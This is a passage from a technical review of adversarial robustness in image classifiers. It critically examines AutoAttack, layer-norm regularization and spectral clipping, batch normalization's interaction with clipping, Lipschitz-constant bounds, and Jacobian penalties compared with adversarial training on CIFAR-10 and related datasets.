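| Neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-winners-take-all activation | 18.50% | 7.40% |

Without the correction, the first of these networks would rank highest. The attack that revealed the neural ODE network's weakness used adversarial images made for the ordinary network it was based on.

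Comparing attacked accuracy with certified accuracy, the share of images a network provably classifies correctly under any attack within the budget, gives a more direct measure of what AutoAttack misses. One small convolutional network on the leaderboard has an attacked accuracy of 32.64% and a certified accuracy of 32.24%, so AutoAttack overstates its robust accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. On MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, Croce and Hein measured an attacked accuracy of 93.96% for a network with a certified accuracy of 93.32%. Both networks were trained to make such proofs possible, and AutoAttack may be less accurate on others.

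*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) presents an attack for defences that add dummy classes to the network. Against these defences, a standard attack can push an image into a dummy class and stop without causing a real error. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) examines rounding errors in the cross-entropy gradient as a cause of overestimated robustness, and notes that some single attacks now outperform ensembles such as AutoAttack.

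Another complaint about AutoAttack is the amount of computation it needs. An image that survives every part of it takes 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 queries. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* cites an earlier method that corrects for rounding errors and gets comparable results in 100 iterations. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes BETA, an attack that targets each wrong class directly and matches AutoAttack's accuracy estimates without restarts. The thesis calls BETA "roughly five times as effective", which must refer to computation, since the estimates are the same.

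*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which uses FGSM and PGD for its main comparison of image classifiers, cites earlier criticism that AutoAttack changes images enough to make the attack easy to detect. Easy detection matters for a system that screens its inputs, but an attack that changes the predicted label within the perturbation budget still lowers the classifier's robust accuracy.

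## Layer norms under AutoAttack, and the norms of robust models

Liang and Huang proved that a robust network can have arbitrarily large layer norms, but the proof leaves open whether shrinking the norms of a real network makes it harder to attack. They tested this in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* by training 68 networks on CIFAR-10 and running AutoAttack on them.

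They used four architectures: VGG-11, a plain stack of layers; ResNet-18, which has residual blocks; SENet-18, which also learns to reweight its channels; and the small RegNetX-200MF. They trained each architecture once without regularization and 16 times with it, using four methods at four strengths each. Two of the methods were ordinary weight decay and Sedghi and colleagues' singular value clipping. The other two were versions of their own method, norm decay, which adds the average norm of the N convolutional and fully connected layers to the loss:

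L(θ) + (β/N) Σᵢ ‖θ⁽ⁱ⁾‖ₚ, with p = 1 or ∞

The ℓ∞ norm of a convolution takes almost no time to compute. One adds up the absolute values of the kernel weights that feed each output channel and takes the largest total. For a 3 × 3 kernel with 256 input and 512 output channels, 100 computations took Liang and Huang 0.009 seconds, compared with 59 seconds for power iteration and 490 for the Fourier method. The gradient of this norm is 1 or −1 for nonzero weights in the channel with the largest total and 0 for all other weights. That channel can change from one update to the next, so Liang and Huang average the gradient over successive updates.

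### Sixty-four regularized networks

At the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and also at 4/255, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of every regularized network to about zero. None of the four methods is therefore a defence at those budgets. To see any differences, Liang and Huang lowered the budget to 1/255, a single brightness step. The table gives accuracy on clean images and then under attack, in per cent:

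| Regularization | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | SENet-18 | RegNetX-200MF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 / 60.2 | 93.2 / 37.0 | 93.1 / 35.7 | 91.8 / 34.8 |
| Weight decay 0.01 | 91.6 / 56.3 | 94.3 / 28.2 | 94.2 / 23.5 | 93.6 / 23.7 |
| Weight decay 0.001 | 91.7 / 60.5 | 94.1 / 33.7 | 93.9 / 32.8 | 94.4 / 30.3 |
| Weight decay 0.0001 | 90.1 / 60.6 | 93.1 / 33.9 | 93.0 / 37.0 | 92.3 / 30.0 |
| Weight decay 0.00001 | 90.2 / 60.3 | 92.7 / 40.9 | 92.4 / 34.8 | 91.3 / 31.0 |
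| Clipping at 0.5 | 87.6 / 48.8 | 93.6 / 35.2 | 93.8 / 30.5 | 93.9 / 27.7 |
| Clipping at 1.0 | 89.1 / 52.2 | 94.0 / 41.7 | 94.2 / 35.6 | 93.4 / 28.8 |
| Clipping at 1.5 | 90.0 / 54.1 | 94.2 / 43.2 | 93.8 / 35.2 | 93.0 / 29.0 |
| Clipping at 2.0 | 89.9 / 56.7 | 93.8 / 39.8 | 94.2 / 37.4 | 92.4 / 28.8 |
| ℓ1 norm decay 0.01 | 88.1 / 56.5 | 92.5 / 24.5 | 92.3 / 33.6 | 93.7 / 29.2 |
| ℓ1 norm decay 0.001 | 91.1 / 62.5 | 93.4 / 37.7 | 93.8 / 36.0 | 92.3 / 31.1 |
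| ℓ1 norm decay 0.0001 | 90.6 / 61.1 | 93.5 / 38.3 | 93.3 / 38.2 | 91.6 / 28.1 |
| ℓ1 norm decay 0.00001 | 90.8 / 60.1 | 93.4 / 37.5 | 93.3 / 36.7 | 91.9 / 34.3 |
| ℓ∞ norm decay 0.01 | 91.8 / 56.9 | 93.0 / 20.0 | 93.0 / 28.6 | 93.4 / 23.2 |
| ℓ∞ norm decay 0.001 | 91.1 / 60.0 | 93.8 / 34.7 | 93.6 / 31.0 | 92.0 / 27.7 |
| ℓ∞ norm decay 0.0001 | 90.8 / 60.8 | 93.1 / 38.9 | 92.8 / 37.6 | 91.8 / 27.9 |
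| ℓ∞ norm decay 0.00001 | 90.6 / 60.1 | 93.0 / 37.6 | 93.2 / 37.4 | 91.9 / 30.6 |

Liang and Huang conclude that norm regularization usually improves clean accuracy but can slightly reduce robustness. Their clean results support the first claim, since 43 of the 64 regularized networks had higher clean accuracy than their unregularized counterparts. The results under attack are more mixed than the second claim suggests.

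The strongest regularization lowered accuracy under attack in all 16 combinations of architecture and method, by 7.8 points on average and by 17 points for ResNet-18 with ℓ∞ norm decay. Of the 48 networks with weaker regularization, 22 were more accurate under attack than the unregularized network. The average change at these weaker settings was close to zero, excluding RegNetX, which lost accuracy at every setting.

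Clipping had opposite effects on two of the architectures. ResNet-18's accuracy rose by 2.8 to 6.2 points when the cap was 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0. VGG-11 lost accuracy at every cap, and lost more as the cap tightened. Both patterns hold across several neighbouring settings, so chance is unlikely to explain either. A study that tested only one of these architectures could therefore have drawn the wrong general conclusion about clipping.

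Many of the smaller differences may be chance, because Liang and Huang give a single accuracy for each setting. The weakest settings give a rough estimate of how much two training runs differ. With batches of 128 images, a common size, weight decay of 0.00001 would shrink the weights by only about 3% over training, so a network trained with it should be nearly equivalent to an unregularized one. Yet its accuracy under attack was 3.9 points higher than the unregularized network's on ResNet-18 and 3.8 points lower on RegNetX. Gains of one or two points elsewhere in the table are therefore weak evidence of a real improvement.

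Liang and Huang also see a trade-off in these results between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. RegNetX shows this trade-off, but the other architectures do not. Across all 64 regularized networks, the two accuracies moved in opposite directions 35 times and in the same direction 28 times, with one tie in clean accuracy. Clipping at 1.5 raised both accuracies for ResNet-18 and lowered both for VGG-11.

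Their explanation for the losses is that a limit on the weights may prevent training from finding a function that changes slowly near the images. Because the training loss favours clean accuracy, the network would then keep that accuracy and lose some of the local smoothness. Measuring the local Lipschitz constants of the 68 networks could test this conjecture.

### Batch normalization can undo the limit

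A different explanation is that the penalties did not control the network's function at all. ResNet-18, SENet-18 and RegNetX normally have batch normalization after each convolution, and norm decay covers only the convolutional and fully connected layers. Batch normalization can cancel a reduction in the weights even if its learned factor γ stays the same. Dividing a convolution's weights by 10 also divides the standard deviation s of its output by 10, so batch normalization multiplies that output by a factor γ/s that is ten times larger. The network then computes the same function as before, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

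Clipping is harder to undo because it changes the direction of the outputs as well as their size, but batch normalization can still restore the overall scale. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram (2024), in *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers*, observed this in a small network on MNIST. As they lowered the cap on the convolution, the norm of the batch normalization layer grew, and the norm of the two layers together fell only slightly. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with every convolution clipped to 1, some pairs of a convolution and its batch normalization layer still had norms far above 1.

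They avoid the problem by clipping the pair as a single linear map. Their method, FastClip, finds the direction v that the map stretches most, using power iteration through automatic differentiation. It then changes the weights so that the stretch in that direction falls from σ to the cap c:

W ← W − λ(σ − c)uvᵀ

Here u is the output direction that corresponds to v, and λ is a step size. For a fully connected layer, λ = 1 clips the singular value exactly. Convolutions need smaller steps, because changing one kernel weight affects every position in the image. The method works with any padding or stride.

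Sedghi and colleagues' clipping method, which Liang and Huang used, is less exact on ordinary networks. It treats the convolution as wrapping around at the edges, and it changes all the singular values at once before looking for a kernel that produces them. Often no such kernel exists. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues give the example of a 1 × 1 kernel with one channel, which multiplies every pixel by the same number. All its singular values are equal, so no kernel of that shape can have only some of them clipped. Inexact clipping may therefore explain some of the inconsistency between architectures in the 2021 experiments.

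Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 whose residual blocks average their two branches, much as Parseval networks do. They also trained a deeper network called DLA. They used PGD with 50 steps and ε = 0.02, and a Carlini-Wagner attack. These are their accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a cap of 1, in per cent:

| Network | Parts under the cap | Clean | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
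| ResNet-18 | None | 94.8 | 22.2 | 13.9 |
| ResNet-18 | Convolutions | 95.3 | 24.5 | 24.3 |
| ResNet-18 | Convolutions and batch normalization, separately | 90.6 | 26.0 | 41.5 |
| ResNet-18 | Convolutions, and each pair as one map | 94.6 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| ResNet-18 without batch normalization | Convolutions | 92.1 | 41.4 | 56.3 |
| DLA | None | 94.8 | 21.7 | 11.2 |
| DLA | Convolutions | 95.5 | 22.5 | 17.1 |
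| DLA | Convolutions and batch normalization, separately | 89.3 | 23.4 | 39.2 |
| DLA | Convolutions, and each pair as one map | 95.0 | 25.9 | 28.2 |

Clipping the pairs kept clean accuracy near that of the ordinary networks and raised accuracy under PGD by 2.9 points on ResNet-18 and 4.3 on DLA. The ResNet-18 gain is only half a point larger than the gain from clipping the convolutions alone, and this difference is smaller than the result's reported spread of 1.6 points. The pairs' norms were also still approaching the cap when training ended, because the method needed very small steps to remain stable.

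The largest gain under PGD, from 24.5% to 41.4%, came when Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues removed batch normalization. They do not report an unclipped ResNet-18 without batch normalization, so the experiment can't show what caused the gain. Earlier studies that they cite found that batch normalization makes networks easier to attack, so part of the gain could have occurred without any clipping. Removing batch normalization is also not always possible, since DLA stayed at the accuracy of random guessing when they tried to train it that way.

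The ResNet-18 with separate caps is a good test of the norm argument because its Lipschitz constant really is bounded. It kept only 26.0% accuracy under PGD. The radius formula suggests that the gaps between its top two scores were too small. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.02 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.11 on CIFAR-10, so even with L = 1, guaranteeing robustness to it requires a gap of 1.57. Ordinary training does not make a network with such small norms produce gaps that wide.

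Both attacks have weaknesses that make the absolute figures doubtful. The unregularized ResNet-18 kept 22.2% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.02, which is about 5/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. In the 2021 experiments, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of regularized ResNet-18s to about zero at 4/255. Either PGD missed many adversarial images, or the 0.02 applies to pixel values after normalization and the budget was only a little over 1/255.

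The Carlini-Wagner results are harder to interpret because the attack had a fixed constant of 0.02 instead of a budget. If the constant is the usual weight on changing the label, the large gains in that column could be partly due to smaller scores.

The gains were larger on MNIST, where ε was 0.1. ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD rose from 15.3% to 47.9% with clipped convolutions, and to 78.5% when the network also had no batch normalization. DLA's accuracy rose from 0.4% to 16.7%. Results varied widely between runs, and the reported spread for the unregularized ResNet-18 was 9.1 points.

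### Clipping at two points in each update

The timing of the projection can matter as much as which layers it covers. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Meets Spectral Norm* (2025) adds spectral norm limits to sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. Each SAM update has two steps. The ascent step moves the weights w a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss L fastest, and the descent step applies the gradient from that worse point to the original weights:

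w⁺ = w + ρ · ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖
w ← w − η · ∇L(w⁺)

The new method, Spectral-SAM, projects each layer's weights back under a spectral norm cap after both steps. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with ResNet-18 and its variant PreActResNet-18, it gave higher accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack than both SAM and a related method, Eigen-SAM.

When the projection followed only the ascent step, singular values grew and robustness fell. A likely reason is that w⁺ is temporary. Projecting it changes where the gradient is computed but does not limit the weights the network keeps. A description such as "training with spectral norm clipping" is therefore incomplete without stating which weights are clipped.

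SAM is a strong baseline for generalization but not for adversarial robustness, because it perturbs weights, not images. A gain over SAM under AutoAttack is evidence that the cap helped in this setting, but not that the method is competitive with adversarial training.

### The layer norms of adversarially trained networks

Liang and Huang also trained their four architectures to be robust without regularizing the norms. They used three kinds of adversarial training: PGD training in Madry's form; adversarial logit pairing, which also rewards similar scores for an image and its perturbed version; and TRADES, which balances the loss on clean images against the change that an attack causes in the predictions. They then computed the ℓ∞ norm of every layer and compared the distributions with those of ordinary networks.

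The robust networks had layer norms at least as large as those of the ordinary networks. The difference was greatest for ResNet-18 and SENet-18, although the adversarially trained versions were far more accurate under AutoAttack at 8/255.

Batch normalization limits what we can conclude from this comparison, as it did in the clipping experiments. The norm of a convolution before batch normalization can have almost any value without affecting the function, and it depends partly on how training went. Rescaling these weights does not change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to them. A plain gradient step therefore always lengthens the weight vector, and larger steps lengthen it more. Liang and Huang used an initial learning rate of 0.1 for adversarial training and 0.01 in their regularization experiments. If the ordinary networks in the comparison came from the regularization experiments,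 the learning rate could account for some of the difference in norms.

Even so, the measurement confirms that trained networks can be robust without small weight norms, as the propositions showed in theory. It cannot show whether reducing the norms would help, because adversarial training changes many properties of a network at once. Large norms could be harmless, or they could reduce robustness by less than the other changes increase it. Only an experiment that changes the norms and keeps the rest of the training fixed can distinguish these possibilities.

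### Separated classes and smoothness near the images

If layer norms are a poor guide to robustness, the local Lipschitz constant near each image is the natural alternative. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, asked first whether image data allow a classifier to be both accurate and smooth near the images. For each training image they found the closest training image of a different class, and did the same for each test image. The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ distances, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

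| Dataset | Between training images | From test to training images | Attack budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

Restricted ImageNet contains images from a subset of the ImageNet classes. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images. In every dataset the classes are more than two budgets apart, as Liang and Huang's existence proof requires. The separation is only three times the budget on SVHN but 36 times on Restricted ImageNet, partly because the budget there is so small.

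Yang and colleagues then proved that a perfectly robust classifier always exists for such data, much as Huster and colleagues had for two classes. If all classes are at least 2r apart from one another, the classifier can score each class by the distance from the image to the nearest member of that class, divided by r, and choose the class with the lowest score. For an image from the data, the correct class scores 0 and every other class scores at least 2, so no perturbation shorter than r can change the choice. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, or about 27/255, and the local Lipschitz constant of each score is at most 1/0.106, or 9.4.

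The proof uses distances to all possible images of each class, but nobody has all of those images. With only the training images, the rule becomes similar to copying the label of the nearest one, and separation between the classes does not guarantee that this label is correct. A test image may be 0.22 from the nearest image of another class and still farther from every training image of its own class. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that how to train such a classifier remains an open question.

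*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that this remaining step can be impossible. It constructs a family of data distributions, each of which has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. A learning algorithm can find a linear classifier with 100% ordinary accuracy for each distribution, but no learning algorithm achieves an average robust accuracy of 51% or more over the family.

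In the construction, the sign of one coordinate always gives the label, so a linear classifier needs only that coordinate. An attacker can flip that sign but not the signs of the other coordinates. Those signs also determine the label, but through a function that differs from one distribution to the next, and a finite sample contains too little information about the function to predict the remaining cases. Real images are surely more regular than this, so the theorem does not imply that robust image classifiers are unlearnable. It does show that the existence of a robust classifier does not guarantee that better training will find it.

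Yang and colleagues also compared existing training methods. Adversarial training, TRADES and robust self-training, which adds unlabelled images to adversarial training, produced the most robust networks, which also had the smallest local Lipschitz constants. All three methods left large gaps between training and test accuracy, on both clean and perturbed images. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the gaps for TRADES and robust self-training and improved test accuracy, accuracy under attack and smoothness on test images.

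This correlation has a more plausible mechanism than the one with layer norms, since a network whose scores hardly change around an image is hard to fool there. But local constants, like global ones, depend on the scale of the scores, so comparing them is informative only alongside the gaps between scores. The correlation also doesn't show that penalizing the local constant would work as well as adversarial training, which may produce smoothness as a by-product of learning to use different features.

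### How the bounds grow in ordinary training

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, computed upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constants of networks trained without norm regularization. The upper bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, and the lower bound is the largest spectral norm of the network's Jacobian at any training image.

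Both bounds rose throughout training. In a fully connected network with 256 hidden units, trained on the small MNIST1D dataset, the lower bound grew 63-fold and the upper bound 66-fold. With 65,536 hidden units, the lower bound grew 40-fold and the upper bound 10-fold. Béthune and colleagues showed that cross-entropy rewards unlimited growth of the scores, but this cannot fully explain the rise, because Khromov and Singh saw similar growth with a squared-error loss.

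The upper bound was useless for deep networks. In a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, it was about 10²⁷ before training and later exceeded the lower bound by about 40 orders of magnitude. Halving the norms of all 50 layers would reduce the bound by only 15 orders of magnitude. In Tsuzuku and colleagues' small MNIST network, the product of the layer norms was too large by a factor of only about 40.

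Khromov and Singh argue that the lower bound is much closer than the product bound to the constant that matters, which is the largest Jacobian norm on and around realistic images. They checked this in a toy problem with two input dimensions by measuring the Jacobian at a million points. The largest norm was 144.2, compared with a lower bound of 135.8 from the training points and a product bound of 389.1. The network was steepest near the decision boundary, and some training points were close enough to the boundary to bring the lower bound near the measured maximum.

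Such a search is not possible for ImageNet, because computing the lower bound once on all the images takes almost as much computation as training the network. For an 18-layer residual network, the researchers took the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms and mixed them at random to make a million new inputs. The norms shifted upwards by less than a factor of two. An attacker might find inputs with larger norms than random mixing does, but an error of 40 orders of magnitude in the lower bound is hard to imagine.

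These measurements help explain why layer norms and robustness can vary independently in trained networks. When the product of the layer norms far exceeds the network's true Lipschitz constant, the norms can change without affecting how the network behaves near any image. This may not hold for a network trained with the product in its loss, since Tsuzuku and colleagues found that such training makes the bound nearly exact.

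### Network size and the law of robustness

Other theoretical work bounds how small a network's Lipschitz constant can be when it fits its training data. Under Bubeck and Sellke's "law of robustness" (2021), fitting n noisy examples of dimension d with p parameters requires a constant of at least roughly √(nd/p) for certain data distributions. Keeping the constant small would then take far more parameters than fitting the data alone. Wu and colleagues (2023) derived a weaker lower bound for arbitrary distributions, which grows as n^(1/d) and does not depend on the number of parameters.

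Mandal, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect these laws to performance under attack on new data. One step bounds the damage an attacker can do on the training set. If the average squared error is R and the attacker can move each input by ρ, the error rises by at most

2Lρ√R + L²ρ²

With R = 0.01, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, it can rise from 0.01 to at most 0.04. Their main result is that requiring good performance under attack on new data does not change how fast the necessary L grows with n, up to constant factors.

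They also tested which law describes real networks better. They trained convolutional networks on 1,000 to 10,000 MNIST images, using ten widths that gave between about 25,000 and 2.4 million parameters. They estimated each network's constant from the steepest change in any output between two training images. Across the 100 combinations of image count and width, excluding a few where the estimate was zero, the constant grew roughly as n^0.16 · p^0.03, where n is the number of images and p the number of parameters. Ten times as many images raised it by about 45%, and ten times as many parameters by 7%. Under Bubeck and Sellke's formula, the same increases would triple it and cut it by two-thirds, respectively. With d set to 10, Wu and colleagues' exponent for n is 0.1, which is much closer to the measured value.

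The experiment is weak evidence for either law. The fitted formula explains only 31% of the variation, and both laws give lower bounds on the constant, which ordinary training does not try to minimize. The estimate may also depend more on the data than on the networks. Mandal and colleagues restrict the outputs to the range from −1 to 1, so if two images of different classes receive opposite extremes, the slope between them is 2 divided by their distance. A larger sample contains closer pairs, which raises the estimate even if the networks are equally smooth. The experiment included no attacks, so the result is not direct evidence about accuracy under attack.

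Khromov and Singh found a different relation to size. As they widened their networks, both of their bounds rose up to a certain width and then fell, a pattern called double descent. They read this as support for the idea that very large networks fit their data more smoothly. They measured derivatives at the images, which can detect steep places that comparing distant pairs of images averages out.

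*The Price of Robustness* (2026) argues that a classifier has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its output jumps from one label to another, and so its robustness cannot be derived from one. It instead relates network size to a measure called class stability. The objection to Lipschitz constants is correct for the labels, but it does not apply to networks that compute continuous scores before choosing a label, because the guaranteed radius follows from the Lipschitz constant of those scores and the gap between them.

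## Penalties on the network's sensitivity at the data

A Jacobian-norm penalty acts on the size of the network's derivative at each training image, so it works even when the product of the layer norms is a very loose bound on it. Roth and colleagues found that such a penalty protected CIFAR-10 networks against a ten-step attack about as well as adversarial training did. They also proved that the two methods are the same under idealized conditions.

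### Finding the most amplified direction

The penalty treats a ReLU network as linear near an image x, with the Jacobian J(x) as its matrix. Let Φ₁ and Φ₂ be diagonal matrices of ones and zeros that record which units in the first and second hidden layers are on at x. With three weight matrices, the Jacobian is

J(x) = W₃ Φ₂ W₂ Φ₁ W₁

The zeros in Φ distinguish this penalty from one on the layers. Suppose a network has two layers that each multiply the first coordinate by 1 and the second by 3, so the product of their norms is 9. At an image where the second hidden unit is off, J(x) passes on only the first coordinate, and its spectral norm is 1. A layer penalty would shrink both factors of 3, but the Jacobian penalty at that image does not. The drawback is that at a test image that switches the unit on, the network still amplifies changes in the second coordinate by 9.

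Forming the matrix J(x) would take too long, so training finds its spectral norm by power iteration:

1. Run the image through the network and record which units are on.
2. Pick a random direction v of length 1 in pixel space.
3. Send v forward through the layers, without their biases and with the recorded units switched off. The result is J(x)v, the change in the scores. Rescale it to length 1 and call it u.
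4. Send u backward through the same layers, as in ordinary backpropagation. The result is J(x)ᵀu. Rescale it to length 1 and use it as the new v.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4. The length of J(x)v approaches the spectral norm σ(J(x)).
6. Add (λ/2)·σ(J(x))² to the loss and update the weights.

Roth and colleagues found a variant slightly more stable numerically. It moves the image a distance ε in the direction v and penalizes the resulting change in the scores:

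(λ/2) · ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖₂²

Where the network is linear, this equals the original penalty with λε² in place of λ. Their ℓ2 settings include an ε of 1.75 for the penalty, the same as the attack budget, which suggests they used this variant in the main experiment. If so, the penalty compared each image with one moved by the full attack budget and was closer to adversarial training than a penalty on the derivative alone would be.

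With ten iterations, the penalty needs ten forward and ten backward passes for every image, as many as adversarial training with ten-step PGD.

This penalty takes more computation than a layer penalty, but batch normalization can't undo it. J(x) describes the whole network, so if a normalization layer restores the amplification that smaller weights removed, the penalty rises again. However, as with layer penalties, training can lower this penalty by shrinking all the scores, which doesn't move the decision boundary.

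### The equivalence theorem

The power iteration above resembles a PGD attack, which also sends an image forward, sends a gradient backward and rescales the result. Roth and colleagues proved when the two coincide. Their theorem covers any operator norm that measures inputs in ℓp and scores in ℓq, where p and q can each be 1, 2 or ∞:

‖J(x)‖ₚ,q = max over ‖v‖ₚ = 1 of ‖J(x)v‖_q

On the other side of the equivalence is a form of adversarial training. The attacker looks for an image x* within an ℓp distance ε of x whose scores are as far as possible from those of x in ℓq. Training minimizes the ordinary loss plus λ times that distance. The theorem states that this is equivalent to penalizing ‖J(x)‖ₚ,q under two conditions:

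- The budget ε is small enough that no perturbation within it switches any ReLU unit on or off.
- The attack's step size goes to infinity.

The first condition makes the network exactly linear for all perturbations within the attacker's budget. A perturbation εv then changes the scores by εJ(x)v, and the Jacobian is the same at every point the attack reaches.

Under the second condition, each step is so large that the projection puts the image on the edge of the budget, at a point that depends only on the latest gradient. In ℓ2 this point is ε times the gradient divided by its length, and in ℓ∞ it is ε times the signs of the gradient. Each attack step therefore multiplies the current direction by J(x), then by J(x)ᵀ, and rescales the result, just as power iteration does.

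The two training objectives then also match. The largest change in the scores is ε‖J(x)‖ₚ,q, so penalizing that change with weight λ is the same as penalizing the norm with weight λε. If ε is 0.1 and the Jacobian norm is 5, for example, the attacker can change the scores by at most 0.5.

The equivalence is between two search procedures, and both can miss the true maximum. For an ℓ∞ attacker and scores measured in ℓ2, computing the norm exactly is NP-hard. For example, if the Jacobian has rows (2, 1) and (0, 2) and the search starts from the direction (1, −1), the forward pass gives (1, −2), of length 2.24. The backward pass gives (2, −3), whose signs are again (1, −1), so the search stops there. But the direction (1, 1) gives (3, 2), of length 3.61. PGD from the same start would also get stuck at (1, −1), even though the network is linear.

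### How far the theorem applies to real training

Ordinary adversarial training differs from the theorem's version in its loss as well as in the two conditions. It normally uses cross-entropy, which depends only on the differences between scores, while the theorem's ℓq distance counts every change in the scores. Suppose the Jacobian of a two-class network has rows (10, 1) and (10, −1). A unit step along the first coordinate raises both scores by 10, a change of length 14.1 that cannot alter the label. A unit step along the second changes the gap between the scores by 2. The norm penalty therefore acts on the first direction, even though a cross-entropy attack would move along the second.

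Trained networks seem less problematic than this example. Roth and colleagues compared adversarial perturbations with the singular vectors of the Jacobian of the features just before the last layer. In every trained network they tested, the perturbations aligned most strongly with the directions the Jacobian amplified most. The alignment with the top direction weakened as the perturbations grew.

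The condition on ReLU units almost certainly fails at realistic budgets, since a network has many thousands of units and some will be close to switching. In practice, the Jacobian only needs to stay roughly constant. Roth and colleagues tested this by moving away from 200 test images in random and adversarial directions and comparing the network's features with the linear prediction. Networks trained with the Jacobian penalty or on adversarial examples stayed close to linear up to about the size of the training budget, even in the adversarial directions. The ordinary network did not, and the largest singular value of its Jacobian rose sharply near the images.

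Both defences also increased the number of units that kept their state when random noise was added to test images, but they had no effect around random points in pixel space, as one would expect from methods that act only at the data.

The researchers tested the effect of step size by training adversarially with increasingly large steps. Accuracy under attack rose at first, then stayed nearly level even for very large steps. They also trained networks from scratch on mixtures of the two objectives and found that one could gradually replace the other.

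This is good evidence that the finished networks are similar, but weaker evidence that the two methods agree throughout training. That is because Roth and colleagues started their regularized networks from an ordinarily trained one, and an ordinary network is far from linear within the budget. They have no proof for the case where units switch, and they describe finding one as highly non-trivial.

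### The CIFAR-10 comparison

Roth and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network with batch normalization and a 28-layer wide residual network with a width factor of 10. They attacked both with ten steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss, using a step size of one fifth of the budget. They set the training budgets to 1.75 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞, the smallest values that made the ordinary network misclassify almost every image.

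A fair comparison has to account for clean accuracy, since a defence can often gain robustness by giving some up. They therefore tuned each penalty until clean accuracy was about the same as with adversarial training:

| Network and training | Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Seven-layer, ordinary | 93.5% |
| Seven-layer, adversarial training in ℓ2 | 83.6% |
| Seven-layer, Jacobian penalty for ℓ2 | 84.6% |
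| Seven-layer, adversarial training in ℓ∞ | 82.9% |
| Seven-layer, Jacobian penalty for ℓ∞ | 83.0% |
| Seven-layer, layer-norm penalty | 81.5% |
| Wide residual, ordinary | 96.3% |
| Wide residual, adversarial training in ℓ2 | 91.8% |
| Wide residual, Jacobian penalty for ℓ2 | 91.3% |

On both architectures, the Jacobian penalty gave about the same accuracy under attack as adversarial training across perturbation sizes, and both did far better than ordinary training. The pattern was similar under ℓ∞ attacks and on SVHN. Yoshida and Miyato's layer penalty barely improved on ordinary training and lowered clean accuracy by 12 points.

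Poor norm estimates do not explain why the layer penalty failed. When Roth and colleagues increased the power iterations from one to ten per update, neither accuracy under attack nor the network's linearity changed noticeably. The layer penalty also left the singular values of the Jacobian almost as large as in the ordinary network, while the Jacobian penalty and adversarial training reduced them considerably.

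Batch normalization may have cancelled part of the layer penalty, but apparently not all of it, since clean accuracy fell by 12 points. The penalty evidently hurt classification without reducing the network's sensitivity at the images. Liang and Huang's results under AutoAttack a year later are compatible with this.

The ℓ2 budget of 1.75 is probably smaller than it looks. If it applied to pixel values from 0 to 1, it would cover every perturbation that the 8/255 budget allows, and adversarial training against it would probably have reduced the wide residual network's clean accuracy more than it did. The researchers standardized each image to unit variance before classification, and the budget may apply to those standardized values. If the pixel values in a typical image have a standard deviation of a quarter of their range, 1.75 corresponds to about 0.44 on the 0-to-1 scale, close to the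 usual 0.5.

The claim of equal robustness also has a margin of error. The curves for the seven-layer network are based on 2,000 test images, so each point has a standard error of up to 1.1 percentage points. The error bands in the plots reflect the choice of test images but not the variation between training runs.

### Could the penalty be masking gradients?

Ten steps of PGD on cross-entropy is a weak test by later standards. Roth and colleagues report that their conclusions also held with more steps, but they did not run AutoAttack or a gradient-free attack. Extra steps don't help if the scale of the network's scores makes the cross-entropy gradient uninformative, and a Jacobian penalty may well change that scale.

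The theorem makes masking less likely because it links the penalty to adversarial training, a defence that has held up against stronger attacks. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network by only three points. If the penalty trains nearly the same network, the drop should be similarly small. The measured linearity also makes masking less likely. When a function is linear throughout the attacker's budget, its gradient at the image points towards the worst perturbation, so gradient attacks should miss few adversarial images.

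The theorem doesn't rule out masking, because the Jacobian can be small at an image even if the score rises steeply nearby. For example, the one-input score ReLU(100(x − 0.01)) has a derivative of 0 at the image x = 0, so the penalty is 0, but the score rises by 2 by x = 0.03. An attack that starts exactly at the image has no gradient to follow, and with a budget of 0.03, a random start lands where the gradient is nonzero only a third of the time. A penalty on the derivative alone would favour such a function. The variant that compares scores a full budget away would detect the rise if its step were in the positive direction.

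The evidence for linearity can't fully rule this out, because the researchers measured linearity only in random directions and in the directions that PGD found. If PGD missed a steep direction, they would have missed it too.

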